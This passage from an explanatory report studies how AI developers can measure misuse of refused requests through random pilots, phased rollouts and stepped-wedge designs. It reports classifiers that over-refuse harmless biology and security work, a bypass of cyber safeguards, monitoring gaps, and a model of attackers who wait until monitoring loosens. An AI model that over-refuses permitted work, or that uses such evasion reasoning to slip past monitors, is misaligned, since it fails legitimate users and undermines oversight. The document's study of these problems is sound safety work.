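Foreign users are even scarcer in some programs. Glasswing's June expansion reached organizations in 15 countries, according to Bloomberg Law, but when Mythos 5.1 launched in September, it was available only to some US organizations. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. Daybreak isn't available in every region either. Government decisions can also interrupt a program. Anthropic had to suspend Mythos 5 because of export controls, and when they were lifted, it restored access for some US organizations. A developer that compared testers before and after such an interruption would be comparing different groups.

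Verification is hardest for people who work alone. Since October 1, 2026, individual Daybreak users have needed a physical security key that meets a particular standard, and a passkey saved on a phone doesn't count. If they turn off the required account security, they have to verify their identity again to regain access. OpenAI's support staff can't overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. An administrator at a large company can handle much of this for employees, but independent researchers have to buy the key, manage the account and deal with any errors themselves.

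In reply, Anthropic says that people don't need its program for everyday work such as reviewing code or fixing known flaws, and that it aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. OpenAI acknowledged in its early guidance that Trusted Access might not suit everyone. It planned to check individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases, so that fewer people would have to join. In the life sciences, it accepts that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers but defends a cautious approach to dual-use questions.

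There is a reasonable case for strict account security, since a hacker who stole a trusted account would inherit its privileges. But the case is weaker for questions whose answers are in any encyclopedia, and each extra requirement makes the testers less like the public. The developer can at least measure this effect by recording where people abandon the application. If 2,400 people open the form and 900 submit it, 1,500 have dropped out before review. A short, optional question about why they stopped would help show whether the obstacle was the identity check, the retention rule or the length of the form.

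## Limited pilots that answer a random share of refused requests

The 600 trusted testers provided little evidence about the other 31,400 low-severity accounts, because the testers had chosen to apply and the invented developer had chosen whom to accept. A limited pilot can remove both choices. For a fixed period, the developer answers a small, randomly chosen share of the accounts it would otherwise refuse.

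### Why the draw should be random

Random selection doesn't depend on users' intent, so an attacker is as likely to be picked as a student. If 1% of the 32,000 low-severity accounts would misuse answers, about 1% of a large random sample would too. The misuse rate among the answered accounts is therefore a fair estimate for those still refused. Random selection also balances traits that nobody recorded, whereas statistical adjustment can only balance traits in the log.

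An opt-in pilot, which answers whoever signs up, has the same selection bias as a trusted-tester program. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) describes how this bias can work in either direction in research on small loans. Unusually enterprising people may be more likely to borrow, which makes loans look more helpful than they are, but people who expect trouble may also borrow more, which makes loans look less helpful. An opt-in malware pilot could likewise attract mostly students or mostly attackers. If the pilot needs consent, for example to longer data retention, the developer can ask for volunteers first and then choose randomly among them, but the result will apply only to people who would volunteer.

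The pilot needs to choose at random which refused requests to answer, because chance variation in the model's own refusals can't replace that selection. Kireyev used such variation to measure how users react to a refusal, but a blanket rule enforced by a separate filter produces none. If the rule is trained into the model, the model may still answer a few requests, but many of those will come from people who found a wording that gets around the rule, and they aren't typical users. Kireyev also prefers a randomized test for measuring effects on a whole population of users when a developer can run one.

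### Precedents in lending and card payments

Some lenders have made loans to a random few of the applicants they would normally reject. In late 2004, a South African lender that charged 200% annual interest suspected that its staff were too strict. Karlan and Zinman worked with it for two months at eight branches, where loan officers approved 1,405 new applicants as usual and rejected 1,492. The officers ruled out loans for 705 of the rejected applicants as "egregious" cases, such as suspected fraud. A computer program then randomly selected some of the other 787 for the officers to approve, giving applicants with better credit scores a 50% chance and those with worse scores a 25% chance.

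The program selected 325 applicants, but the officers, whose pay rewarded caution, lent to only 172 (53%) of them. Borrowers repaid 71.5% of these loans in full, compared with 76.4% of the loans that officers had approved in the usual way. Karlan and Zinman estimate that the extra loans were profitable, though they call the amounts speculative. The officers probably lent to the most promising of the selected applicants, so the full group of 787 would likely have had a lower repayment rate.

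A test at another lender, Monedo, had a much worse result. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66% of 1,967 randomly approved loans went bad, against 39% of those Monedo had approved normally. Because the random sample includes people Monedo would have accepted anyway, the rate among those it normally rejected would be higher than 66%. At its usual acceptance rate of 20% to 40%, the figures imply a rate between 73% and 84%.

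Kozodoi and colleagues also used the random sample to check methods that do without one. Giving extra weight to accepted applicants who resembled rejected ones did not, overall, improve estimates of a scoring model's accuracy. Filling in the missing outcomes from earlier risk scores reduced the typical error by about 90% on one common measure. However, lenders build those scores from loans they have made, and a developer with a blanket refusal has no equivalent data. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) reports that the credit researchers Crook and Banasik tested the assumption behind inferring rejected applicants' behavior from that of accepted ones, and found that it held only under narrow conditions. That paper concerns automated trading, where a program can keep watching the market after turning down a trade. AI developers have no equivalent way to follow up on refused requests.

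Card payments are a closer parallel, since some of the people a payment firm blocks intend harm. In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explains how the payment company Stripe lets through a few of the charges its fraud model would have blocked. In Manapat's made-up example, the model would block 100,000 of a million charges, but Stripe lets a random 5% of those through. Of these 5,000 charges, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each represents 20 charges the model would have blocked, so the model must be catching about 80,000 frauds. If another 10,000 frauds score too low to be blocked, the model catches 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

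### Setting up the pilot

The invented developer could run its pilot in seven steps.

1. **Sort accounts by severity.** The developer has already done this.
2. **Exclude anything that could cause irreversible or mass harm.** All 8,000 accounts with more serious questions stay out, like the lender's egregious cases. The developer also keeps refusing serious requests from admitted accounts, so someone who gets in with a question about a famous virus can't go on to ask for working ransomware.
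3. **Randomize by account.** If the developer answered 5% of requests instead, a user who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of at least one answer. Manapat gives similar advice for payments, where a thief may try the same card ten times in a row, and recommends allowing or blocking a whole payment session together. Someone with ten accounts would still have a 40% chance of getting at least one admitted, so the developer should treat linked accounts as one and draw only from accounts that existed before the pilot.
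4. **Set the admission shares.** The simplest choice is one share for everyone. Manapat prefers a share that falls as the risk score rises, perhaps to one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at the top, because there is little to learn from charges that are almost certainly fraudulent. The developer should record each account's share, since it can't weight the results without it.
5. **Monitor both groups.** Reviewers read the admitted accounts' conversations and count misuse as they did for the trusted testers. The shadow classifier keeps running on the refused accounts as well, so that the developer can compare the two groups week by week.
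6. **Wait for harm to appear.** Manapat allows 60 days for cardholders to notice and dispute a fraudulent charge. Karlan and Zinman surveyed applicants after 6 to 12 months and checked credit records for up to 27 months. The malware developer could give answers for one month and count any misuse it discovers in the following 60 days, including from reports by victims or security companies.
7. **Weight the results.** Each misuser counts as one divided by the account's admission share.

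Even after this wait, the developer may not have heard of every attack, and a pilot with no reported misuse can't rule out misuse by people who hold back until it ends.

### Four misusers in 1,600 accounts

The developer admits 5% of the 32,000 low-severity accounts, which is 1,600, and finds that four of them misuse the access. The estimate for the whole group is

estimated misusers = 4 × (1 / 0.05) = 80

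This is 0.25% of the accounts. The 95% interval is wide because there were only four cases, running from about 22 to 205 accounts, but even the upper end is below the developer's limit of 320.

That margin depends on how much misuse the reviewers catch. If they catch only half, the estimate doubles to 160 accounts and the upper end rises to 410, which is over the limit. The upper end stays under 320 only if they catch at least 64% of it. The interval also assumes that the four accounts belong to four different people.

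Suppose 400 of the 1,600 admitted accounts don't ask another malware question during the month. The misuse rate among the rest would be 4 out of 1,200, or 0.33%, but applying this rate to all 32,000 accounts would overestimate misuse, since about a quarter of them wouldn't return either. Karlan and Zinman handled their loan officers' reluctance in the same way, by comparing everyone the program had selected with everyone it hadn't, whether or not they got a loan. Comparing only the people who got loans would have let the officers' choices bias the result.

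The weights matter more when the shares are unequal. Suppose the developer had instead admitted 5% of 28,000 accounts with general questions and 2% of 4,000 accounts with more pointed ones. If it found three misusers in the first group and one in the second, the estimate would be 3/0.05 + 1/0.02 = 110 accounts, and the one misuser in the second group would account for 50 of them. When Stripe tracked its model's accuracy over a rolling 90 days, the figures jumped whenever a charge admitted with a one in 10,000 chance entered or left the period, because that charge had a weight of 10,000.

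*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes a general limit on estimates from partly observed cases, using illnesses that are detected only in patients whom doctors decide to test. The variance of an inverse-weighted estimate can grow in proportion to 1/[η(1 − η)], where η is the smallest chance that any case has of being observed. This factor is about 21 if a pilot answers a random 5% of refused requests and about 1,000 if it answers 0.1%. If it answers none, the weight is undefined.

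The pilot therefore provides no evidence about the 8,000 excluded accounts. Their misuse rate could be 0.25% or 25%, and admitting more low-severity accounts wouldn't narrow that range. Studies with similar designs can reach different results in different groups. In South Africa, Karlan and Zinman found that access to loans improved applicants' lives on average, although it may have increased stress. *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* (2010), their study of small-business owners in Manila, found little support for the usual claim that such loans raise profits and household consumption.

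### Choosing a size and a stopping point

Before the pilot starts, the developer should decide how many cases of misuse would end it early. A fixed count works better than a fixed rate, because one misuser among the first 20 accounts would already put the rate at 5%. A count also lets the team check every day without raising the chance of a false alarm, since the total can only go up.

The table compares three pilots and gives their rounded chances of stopping. Each would reach its stopping count only about 2% of the time if misuse were exactly at the 1% limit.

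| Accounts admitted | Cases that stop the pilot | Chance of stopping if misuse is 1% | If misuse is 2% | If misuse is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 | 2% | 20% | 55% |
| 600 | 12 | 2% | 55% | 95% |
| 1,600 | 25 | 2% | 90% | Over 99% |

With 200 accounts, the developer would have an almost 50% chance of missing a misuse rate three times its limit. A lower stopping count would catch more bad pilots but would also end more acceptable ones.

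A pilot can run to completion and still fail. If 11 of 600 accounts misuse their access, the pilot finishes, but the estimated rate is 1.8%. To conclude that misuse is below 1%, the developer needs the upper end of the 95% interval to be below 1%. A pilot of 200 accounts can't show this even with no misuse, because the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5%. A pilot of 600 passes with at most one case of misuse, and a pilot of 1,600 with at most eight. If the true rate is 0.25%, the 600-account pilot would pass only about 56% of the time, compared with about 98% for the larger one.

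Wei approaches the stopping decision from another direction, by asking when accepting one more person stops being worth the risk. In this model, a good outcome earns 1 − c, a bad one costs c, and a rejection earns nothing, so accepting people breaks even when a share c of them turn out well. After n observations with an estimated success rate p, the value of the best policy is

V(n, p) = max{p − c + γ[p × V(n + 1, p₊) + (1 − p) × V(n + 1, p₋)], 0}

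p₊ and p₋ are the updated estimates after a good and a bad outcome, respectively, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that sets how much future results count. The term p − c is the immediate gain or loss from accepting someone, and the bracketed term is the value of what the decision-maker could do next. When the sum falls below zero, the best choice is to stop for good.

Suppose that c is 0.7, γ is 0.99, and two of three people have turned out well. Accepting a fourth has an expected loss of about 0.03, but there is a two-in-three chance that the person turns out well. That would raise the estimate to 75%, and accepting everyone afterwards would then have an expected value of 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5, so continuing is clearly worthwhile. If 200 of 300 people had turned out well, one more good outcome would barely change the estimate, and it would be better to stop.

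Wei proves that the best policy follows this pattern in general, starting lenient and growing stricter as evidence accumulates, until the bar reaches the break-even rate. The stopping counts in the table tighten similarly, from a misuse rate of 3% at 200 accounts to 2% at 600 and about 1.6% at 1,600. The developer shouldn't take its exact thresholds from Wei's model, though, because the model treats all people as alike and all failures as equally harmful. It also assumes that each outcome is known before the next decision, whereas misuse of a malware answer may take weeks to appear.

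If the goal is instead the average reward over an unlimited future, with no discounting, Wei finds that the best policies never stop accepting people entirely, because any finite loss from learning becomes negligible when spread over infinitely many cases. That is a poor argument for answering attackers indefinitely, because the harm to victims of even a finite number of attacks is not negligible. A better reason to keep answering a small random share of refused requests after the pilot, provided they remain low-severity, is that a filter blocks the cases needed to improve it. Manapat describes a fraud model that did much worse after a yearly retraining, mainly because its predecessor had been blocking the fraud the new model needed to learn from. A developer that replaces its blanket refusal with a narrower filter will face the same problem.

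### Knowingly answering harmful requests

A developer that runs this pilot expects to answer some people who mean harm. Kireyev calls deliberately answering prompts that a policy would refuse "an ethics burden", and the burden is heavier here than in the earlier experiments. In Manapat's hypothetical example, a risk team allows $10,000 a month for fraud that the company deliberately lets through, and a payment firm can repay whoever loses that money. But a malware victim hasn't agreed to take part in the pilot and may never learn that it contributed to the attack.

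The main reply is that the severity limit keeps the expected harm small. If 1% of accounts were misusers and access raised each one's chance of a successful attack by one percentage point, the pilot would lead to an expected 0.16 additional successful attacks, compared with 3.2 if the developer lifted the refusal for all 32,000 accounts. Lifting it without a pilot would also leave no refused group for comparison. Keeping the refusal forever would avoid this harm but deny answers to every legitimate user. These figures support a pilot for low-severity questions but not for biological weapons, where no sample is small enough for the information gained to justify the risk.

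The developer can reduce the risk further by refusing accounts whose past requests reviewers have confirmed as misuse. It already knows these users' intent, and it can add them to the final count of misuse.

A pilot could also answer with a weaker model. Attackers would get less help, and users would still reveal some of their intentions through their follow-up questions. But an attacker who finds the answers useless may leave before doing anything that reviewers would recognize as misuse, so the pilot could underestimate misuse of the stronger model.

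Partial answers have a similar drawback. The assistant might explain what a virus does to an infected machine but leave out the code. Some attackers would press for the missing part, but so would some analysts who need it to write a detection rule, so persistence would not reliably indicate misuse. The results would apply only to partial answers, which is no disadvantage if the developer intends to adopt a policy of giving partial answers. For low-severity questions, a partial answer may be all that most users want.

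People may also object to the lottery itself. Wei notes that random decisions are controversial when the consequences are serious. But the South African lender drew only from applicants it had already rejected, so nobody lost a loan they would otherwise have received, and the malware pilot takes nothing away from the accounts it leaves out. Wei also notes that a policy that grows stricter over time favors whoever arrives first. Drawing all 1,600 accounts at once avoids this problem.

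The lender didn't tell applicants that chance had played a part. A developer could be more open by stating in its terms that it sometimes tests different rules on different accounts, without telling users which group they are in or when the test ends.

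## Phased rollouts and what each step shows

The pilot suggested that misuse among the hypothetical developer's 32,000 low-severity accounts is below the developer's 1% limit, so the developer could now lift the refusal for all of them at once. A phased rollout takes longer, but it lets the developer stop early if the pilot's estimate was too low or if people behave differently once access is common.

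### Four ways to widen access

A developer can widen access by topic, by user group, by product or by share of traffic, and the choice affects what it can learn.

Developers who widen access by topic usually start with the least dangerous questions. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories, from prohibited to benign. It counts taking malware apart as benign but prohibits writing, improving or debugging it. A developer with such a list can open one category and measure misuse there. The result is weak evidence about the next category, because more dangerous topics attract different people and the answers give them more help.

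A topic can also become less dangerous while the refusal is still in force. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. If no other tool could find the flaw at the time, a model that found it would have helped attackers a great deal. Today every scanner detects it, so the same help adds nothing. When a model adds no capability, the expected harm is zero, and the developer can lift the refusal regardless of the misuse rate.

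Widening by user group lets the developer start with people it can supervise closely. In cybersecurity, Anthropic started with selected defenders in April 2026 and followed with a larger program for professionals in October, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). But a low misuse rate in one group doesn't predict the rate in another. The developer must also be able to tell the groups apart. In June, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

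Relaxing a rule one product at a time can create a useful, if unplanned, comparison. In August, Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology rules in its own apps and developer platform, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Until they did, cloud customers still had the old rules. Those customers probably differ from app users, so a developer in this position should compare how much the share of harmful requests changed in each group, rather than the shares themselves. If the share rose by 0.3 percentage points in the apps and by 0.2 points on the clouds, the new rules would account for about 0.1 points, provided both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

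The developer can extend the pilot by giving access to a growing share of accounts, for example 5%, then 25%, then all of them. As long as accounts are chosen at random, the developer can still fairly compare those with access to those without. It can also combine this with another method, for example by opening one topic to a random quarter of accounts.

### Fable 5's biology rule

The biology safeguards on Fable 5 are an example of widening access by topic. When Anthropic launched the model on June 9, 2026, its classifiers blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that users complained that harmless requests triggered the safeguards, sometimes stopping a session mid-task.

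Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules for which content is allowed or blocked, and described benign uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and tested it.

The new classifier took effect on August 6. In Anthropic's testing, it reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% across the company's products. Fable 5 could now help users with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons, and give doctors more help with clinical tasks. The classifier still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design and sent them to Opus 5, a newer model than the fallback used at launch. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still unsuitable for professional biology research.

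The 85% measures the fall in blocks, not the misuse rate. Suppose the old classifier blocked 1,000 biology requests, 10 of them harmful, and the new one blocks only 150 of the same 1,000. Blocks fall by 85% whether those 150 include all 10 harmful requests or only five. In the first case, the update unblocks 850 harmless requests and no harmful ones. In the second, the stronger model now receives the other five harmful requests.

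In its account of the change, Anthropic credits clearer rules, expert advice, retraining and testing, but gives no misuse rate from before or after it. Deciding without that rate is reasonable when a model will be explaining a cholesterol result, because the explanation gives an attacker nothing. It wouldn't be enough for deciding whether to let a model answer virology questions, because an answer might help an attacker a great deal, so the number of attackers matters.

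### Fable 5's cyber safeguards

In April 2026, Anthropic said it would restrict Mythos Preview and test new cybersecurity safeguards on less capable models first. That month it released the first of these, Claude Opus 4.7, with safeguards that automatically block prohibited and high-risk cyber requests. Anthropic said that what it learned from real use would help it work towards a broad release of models as capable as Mythos.

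A trial like this can show how often a classifier blocks ordinary security work and how people try to get around it, but not how many attackers a stronger model would attract. Opus 4.7 was less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had experimented with reducing those abilities during training, so attackers had less reason to use it. The false-positive rate may also differ for Fable 5, because it launched with a wider safety margin.

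Because of this margin, a request has to look clearly safe to get through, so the classifier is less likely to miss a harmful one. The margin also limits the damage from a minor bypass, which may reach only the harmless requests inside the margin. As a result, Anthropic also blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests, such as requests to scan publicly accessible systems.

By June 12, three days after the launch, the US government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards. It imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model. In Anthropic's later tests, several weaker models found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found, according to the researchers' report. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the single demonstration of an attack. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only routine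 defensive work.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong.

This episode led to stricter safeguards, again without a published misuse rate. The bypass gave some evidence of what the classifier missed and, through the comparison with weaker models, of added capability, but not of how many users would have exploited the weakness. The 99% figure applies to one technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop a new one.

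Anthropic later relaxed part of the rule. With Fable 5.1, released in September, it let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin because the model had stronger cyber skills. It reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had "at launch", but Fable 5 launched before the stricter classifier of July, so the comparison leaves out the change that probably annoyed programmers most.

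The latest change came in November with Fable 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's early testing found about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but a count of blocks can't confirm that. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research.

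### What "less than 5% of sessions" measures

At launch, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in "less than 5% of sessions" on average. That figure is a fallback rate:

fallback rate = (blocked benign sessions + blocked harmful sessions) / all sessions

The share of sessions that the classifier flags includes both harmful and benign sessions and leaves out harmful ones the classifier missed, so it is neither a false-positive rate nor a misuse rate.

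Suppose users start a million sessions, 40,000 of them about biology or cybersecurity, and the classifier blocks exactly those 40,000. The fallback rate is 4%. If all the blocked sessions are benign, the false-positive rate is also 4% overall, but it is 100% for sessions on these two subjects. If users are seeking to cause harm in 400 of the blocked sessions, the fallback rate is still 4%.

In independent tests, results varied widely with the mix of questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, while the rate was about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Another firm, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The testers meant no harm, but these fallbacks and refusals aren't necessarily all false positives, since some questions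 may have concerned work that Anthropic intends to block.

How Fable 5 handles a block also affects the count. In Anthropic's apps, a conversation normally stays with the weaker model after a fallback, so ten biology questions in one conversation may produce only one block. If the user switches back to Fable 5, the original question is still in the conversation and can trigger another block. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so they may block a request because of text the user never typed.

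### Before-and-after comparisons

Comparing figures from before and after a step is the simplest way to evaluate it, but can mislead badly when the model, its users and its classifiers change together, as they did with Fable 5. The day after launch, Anthropic agreed to make its hidden limits on AI-development requests visible and warned that users might see more false positives (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Most subscribers had Fable 5 at no extra cost before the suspension. After its return, they could use it for up to half of their weekly limits until July 7 and then had to pay with usage credits.

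The September release changed even more. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports better coding, new safeguards for businesses and a 75% cut in the price of reusing information the model has already processed. This makes long-running automated tasks cheaper and may attract customers with different requests. By September, Anthropic was also charging for some blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. These included biology requests stopped before the model had written anything. If the charge makes people retry less often, the number of blocks will fall without the classifier becoming more accurate.

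A misuse rate can change simply because the number of legitimate users changes. The invented developer estimated 1,025 harmful requests among 200,000, or 0.51%. If a price cut brought in 50,000 more requests from students, all harmless, the rate would fall to 0.41% even though the number of harmful requests stayed the same. A developer that had relaxed its rule in the same month might wrongly conclude that the new rule had reduced misuse.

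The 85% reduction in biology fallbacks and the later 40% reduction can't be multiplied to conclude that 9% of the original number remain, unless we know how Fable 5.1 compared with the updated Fable 5 on the same requests. The 85% figure compares two classifiers on Fable 5, while the 40% figure compares Fable 5.2 with Fable 5.1.

A measure that runs continuously across releases would help. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes one that Anthropic has run since June on every model since Fable 5. After each response, Claude privately assesses whether the conversation involves potential harm. On Fable 5, this found 78% of the potentially harmful conversations flagged by a more expensive classifier and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% leaves out harmful conversations that both methods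 missed. Since Claude does the assessing, a new model may apply a slightly different standard, so the number of flags could change even if users' behavior doesn't.

Where possible, the developer should change only one thing per step and keep the old classifier running in shadow mode after a new one takes over. Even then, misuse rates drift within a single deployment, as OpenAI found, so the developer also needs a group still under the old rule.

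### The stepped-wedge design

A stepped-wedge design provides that group without permanently denying anyone access. The developer divides the accounts into groups and gives them access one group at a time, in random order. Until the last step, some accounts still have their requests refused, and they show what would have happened without the change. Medical researchers used the design in the Gambia in the 1980s to introduce a hepatitis B vaccine area by area.

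The hypothetical developer has 30,400 low-severity accounts left after the pilot and randomly divides them into four groups of 7,600. No group has access in the first month, and one more group gets access in each of the next four months. Every month, reviewers count the accounts in each group that were used to seek harm. They see only the prompts, because the replies would reveal which accounts had access. Bold figures in the table mark groups with access.

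| Month | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | **19** | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | **29** | **29** | 22 | 22 |
| 4 | **24** | **24** | **24** | 17 |
| 5 | **19** | **19** | **19** | **19** |

Group B's count rises from 12 to 29 in the month it gains access, an increase of 17 accounts. The count in the two refused groups also rises that month, from 12 to 22, while a famous virus is in the news. Subtracting that increase of 10 leaves an effect of 7 accounts. A before-and-after comparison of Group B alone would suggest that access had more than doubled misuse.

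With real data, a statistical model would estimate the effect from all the months together:

count in group g in month t = aᵍ + bₜ + θ × access

Here, aᵍ allows for lasting differences between groups, bₜ allows for events that affect every group in a given month, and access is 1 if the group has access and 0 otherwise. The effect of access is θ, which is seven accounts per group in this example.

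The seven are only the extra accounts that seek harm, perhaps because some attackers who would have given up after a refusal keep asking. In an ordinary month, 19 misusers per group get answers in total, or 0.25%, the same as in the pilot. The developer should compare the 19 with its limit, which is 76 accounts for a group of this size, and use the seven to judge whether opening access changes behavior.

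The table leaves out random variation. With counts this small, the 95% interval for the difference in month 2 alone would run from about −2 to 16 accounts, so the true effect could be zero. Averaging the differences over months 2, 3 and 4 narrows the interval to about 1 to 13 if the monthly counts are independent. They probably aren't, because some of the same people will appear in more than one month, so the interval should be wider.

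The simple model also assumes that access has the same effect in a group's first month as in its third. If attackers need time to learn how to use the answers, misuse will grow in the groups that gained access first. The developer can check for this by estimating a separate effect for each month since a group gained access, but this requires more data.

Account sharing can weaken the comparison. If one employee has access and a colleague doesn't, the colleague can borrow the account, which makes the two groups look more alike than they should. Assigning everyone at a company to the same group prevents much of this. The developer also has to assign accounts opened during the rollout to groups at random, because if every new account got access immediately, anyone in a refused group could open another.

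In month 5 no refused group remains, so the developer can't tell whether a later rise comes from access or from events elsewhere. If the developer still has doubts, it can give most of Group D access and keep refusing a small random share for a few more months.

### Detection lag and the length of a step

Detection lag is the time between an act of misuse and when the developer discovers it. The lag is short when the misuse is obvious from a single prompt, since an assessment like Anthropic's takes place right after the response. It is longer when the misuse shows only across many requests, which is why, as Help Net Security notes, Fable 5.2's safeguards monitor for patterns across requests.

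Actual damage takes the longest to detect. A user may wait weeks before using an answer, the victim may take months to notice the attack, and someone then has to trace it to the assistant.

Suppose that, judging by past abuse of other topics, the developer finds 30% of the misuse it will ever find within 30 days of a group gaining access, 70% within 60 days and 90% within 90. It can then correct an early count:

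expected cases = cases found so far / share usually found by now

If the developer has found six misusers in Group A after 30 days, it should expect about 20 in the end, well below the limit of 76. If it has found 24, the rate so far is only 0.3%, but the expected total of 80 is over the limit. These projections are rough, because a few more or fewer early cases would change them considerably.

The lag determines how much the developer knows at each decision. With monthly steps, the developer has found only 30% of Group A's cases when it decides on Group B. By the time it decides on Group D, it has found 90% of Group A's cases but only 30% of Group C's. With 90-day steps, it would have found 90% of the latest group's cases before each decision.

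However, Groups B, C and D would then wait an extra 60, 120 and 180 days. At the average of five requests per account a month, they would send about 456,000 requests during the extra wait, and the assistant would refuse them all, even though nearly all would be legitimate. A compromise is to use the reviewers' monthly counts for the early steps and wait for slower evidence before the last step, which leaves no refused group for comparison.

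The developer needs a good estimate of the lag. The pilot found only four misusers, too few to show how lags vary, and past misuse on other topics may have taken more or less time to detect than malware misuse will. Early rollout data also make the lag look too short. After 30 days, every case the developer knows about took less than 30 days to find, because it hasn't found the slower ones yet.

Data retention also limits which cases the developer can investigate. Anthropic's 30-day rule, for example, allows longer storage only for some data, such as flagged conversations. Under a rule like this, if a victim reports an attack on day 60, the attacker's conversation will probably be gone unless it was flagged. The unflagged cases would be especially useful for correcting the misuse estimate because the classifier missed them. The developer could keep the text of conversations until the step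 ends, but this would reduce users' privacy.

Monitoring can have gaps. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off for these chats over 11 months, a gap Anthropic disclosed in an August report. A similar gap in a phased rollout could produce a low misuse count because misuse went undetected, though this case isn't evidence of misuse by the public. The developer can check for gaps by regularly sending test requests that the monitoring should flag, and can exclude from a step's results any days on which the monitoring failed.

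## Adversaries who wait until the pilot is over

The invented developer's pilot should have measured demand from students and analysts fairly well, because they have little reason to hide what they want or to put off asking. Attackers may do both. A waiting adversary intends misuse but holds back until a pilot has ended and access is wider or less watched, so they look like a harmless user in the pilot's figures.

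Other attackers don't appear in the figures. The developer excludes some by refusing the 8,000 accounts with more serious questions and any account with confirmed misuse. Some attackers gave up on the assistant after a refusal and now use another company's model. Others will open an account only when they hear that the assistant answers malware questions, but the pilot included only accounts that existed before it began. Random selection can't correct for any of this, because it shows only how people with existing accounts behave during a pilot.

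### When waiting pays

An attacker who already has access can act now or hold back until general release. Waiting is the better choice if

δᵀ × (1 − s₂) × V₂ > (1 − s₁) × V₁

V₁ is the value of a successful attack now and V₂ is its value after release, while s₁ and s₂ are the developer's chances of stopping the attack at each of those times. T is the number of months until release. The discount factor δ is the value today of a prize worth 1 next month. It is below 1 because delay hurts attackers too. For example, the target may fix the flaw they planned to use.

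Suppose the prize is worth 100 at either time, release is six months away and δ is 0.95. The developer has a 60% chance of stopping an attack during the pilot and a 10% chance after release. Acting now is worth 40 to the attacker and waiting is worth 0.95⁶ × 90, or about 66, so the attacker waits. The pilot would have to last about 16 months to make acting now the better choice, and the developer would be refusing most of its legitimate users throughout. If the chance of stopping an attack stays at 60% after release, waiting is worth only about 29, so the attacker has no reason to wait. Monitoring could be somewhat weaker after release and still remove that reason, as long as the chance of stopping an attack is at least about 46%.

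The result depends on several assumptions, and the table shows what happens when some of them change.

| Situation | Value of acting now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 | 66 |
| Release is 16 months away | 40 | 40 |
| Monitoring stays at 60% | 40 | 29 |
| Monitoring stays at 60%, but the prize is worth 150 after release | 40 | 44 |
| The attacker sees only a 50% chance that release will happen | 40 | 33 |
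| An attacker who fails now can try again after release | 80 | 66 |

An attacker who can easily return after a ban has little reason to wait for a pilot to end. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes one operator who regained access within days of a ban. It also describes a campaign, which Anthropic attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, to train other models on Claude's answers. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second set of accounts. Attackers like these might misuse a pilot straight away. Waiting makes more sense for someone who has only one verified identity, or a trick that will stop working once the developer has seen it.

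The attacker also has to know that a pilot is running. The hypothetical developer doesn't tell users which rules apply to them, so an attacker who suddenly gets an answer can't be sure whether it comes from a test or a permanent change. Someone with two unlinked accounts, one answered and one refused, could work out that it's a test. Waiting is probably a bigger problem in publicly announced pilots and trusted-tester programs, where people know they are being monitored and by whom.

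It is hard to tell whether an adversary waited deliberately or just started late. Anthropic describes a group in Russia that opened its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but began work on a swarm of armed drones only in mid-May. The group used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. It may have been busy with other projects rather than waiting, but anyone running a pilot in March would have counted all nine accounts as harmless.

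### Building trust and raising the stakes

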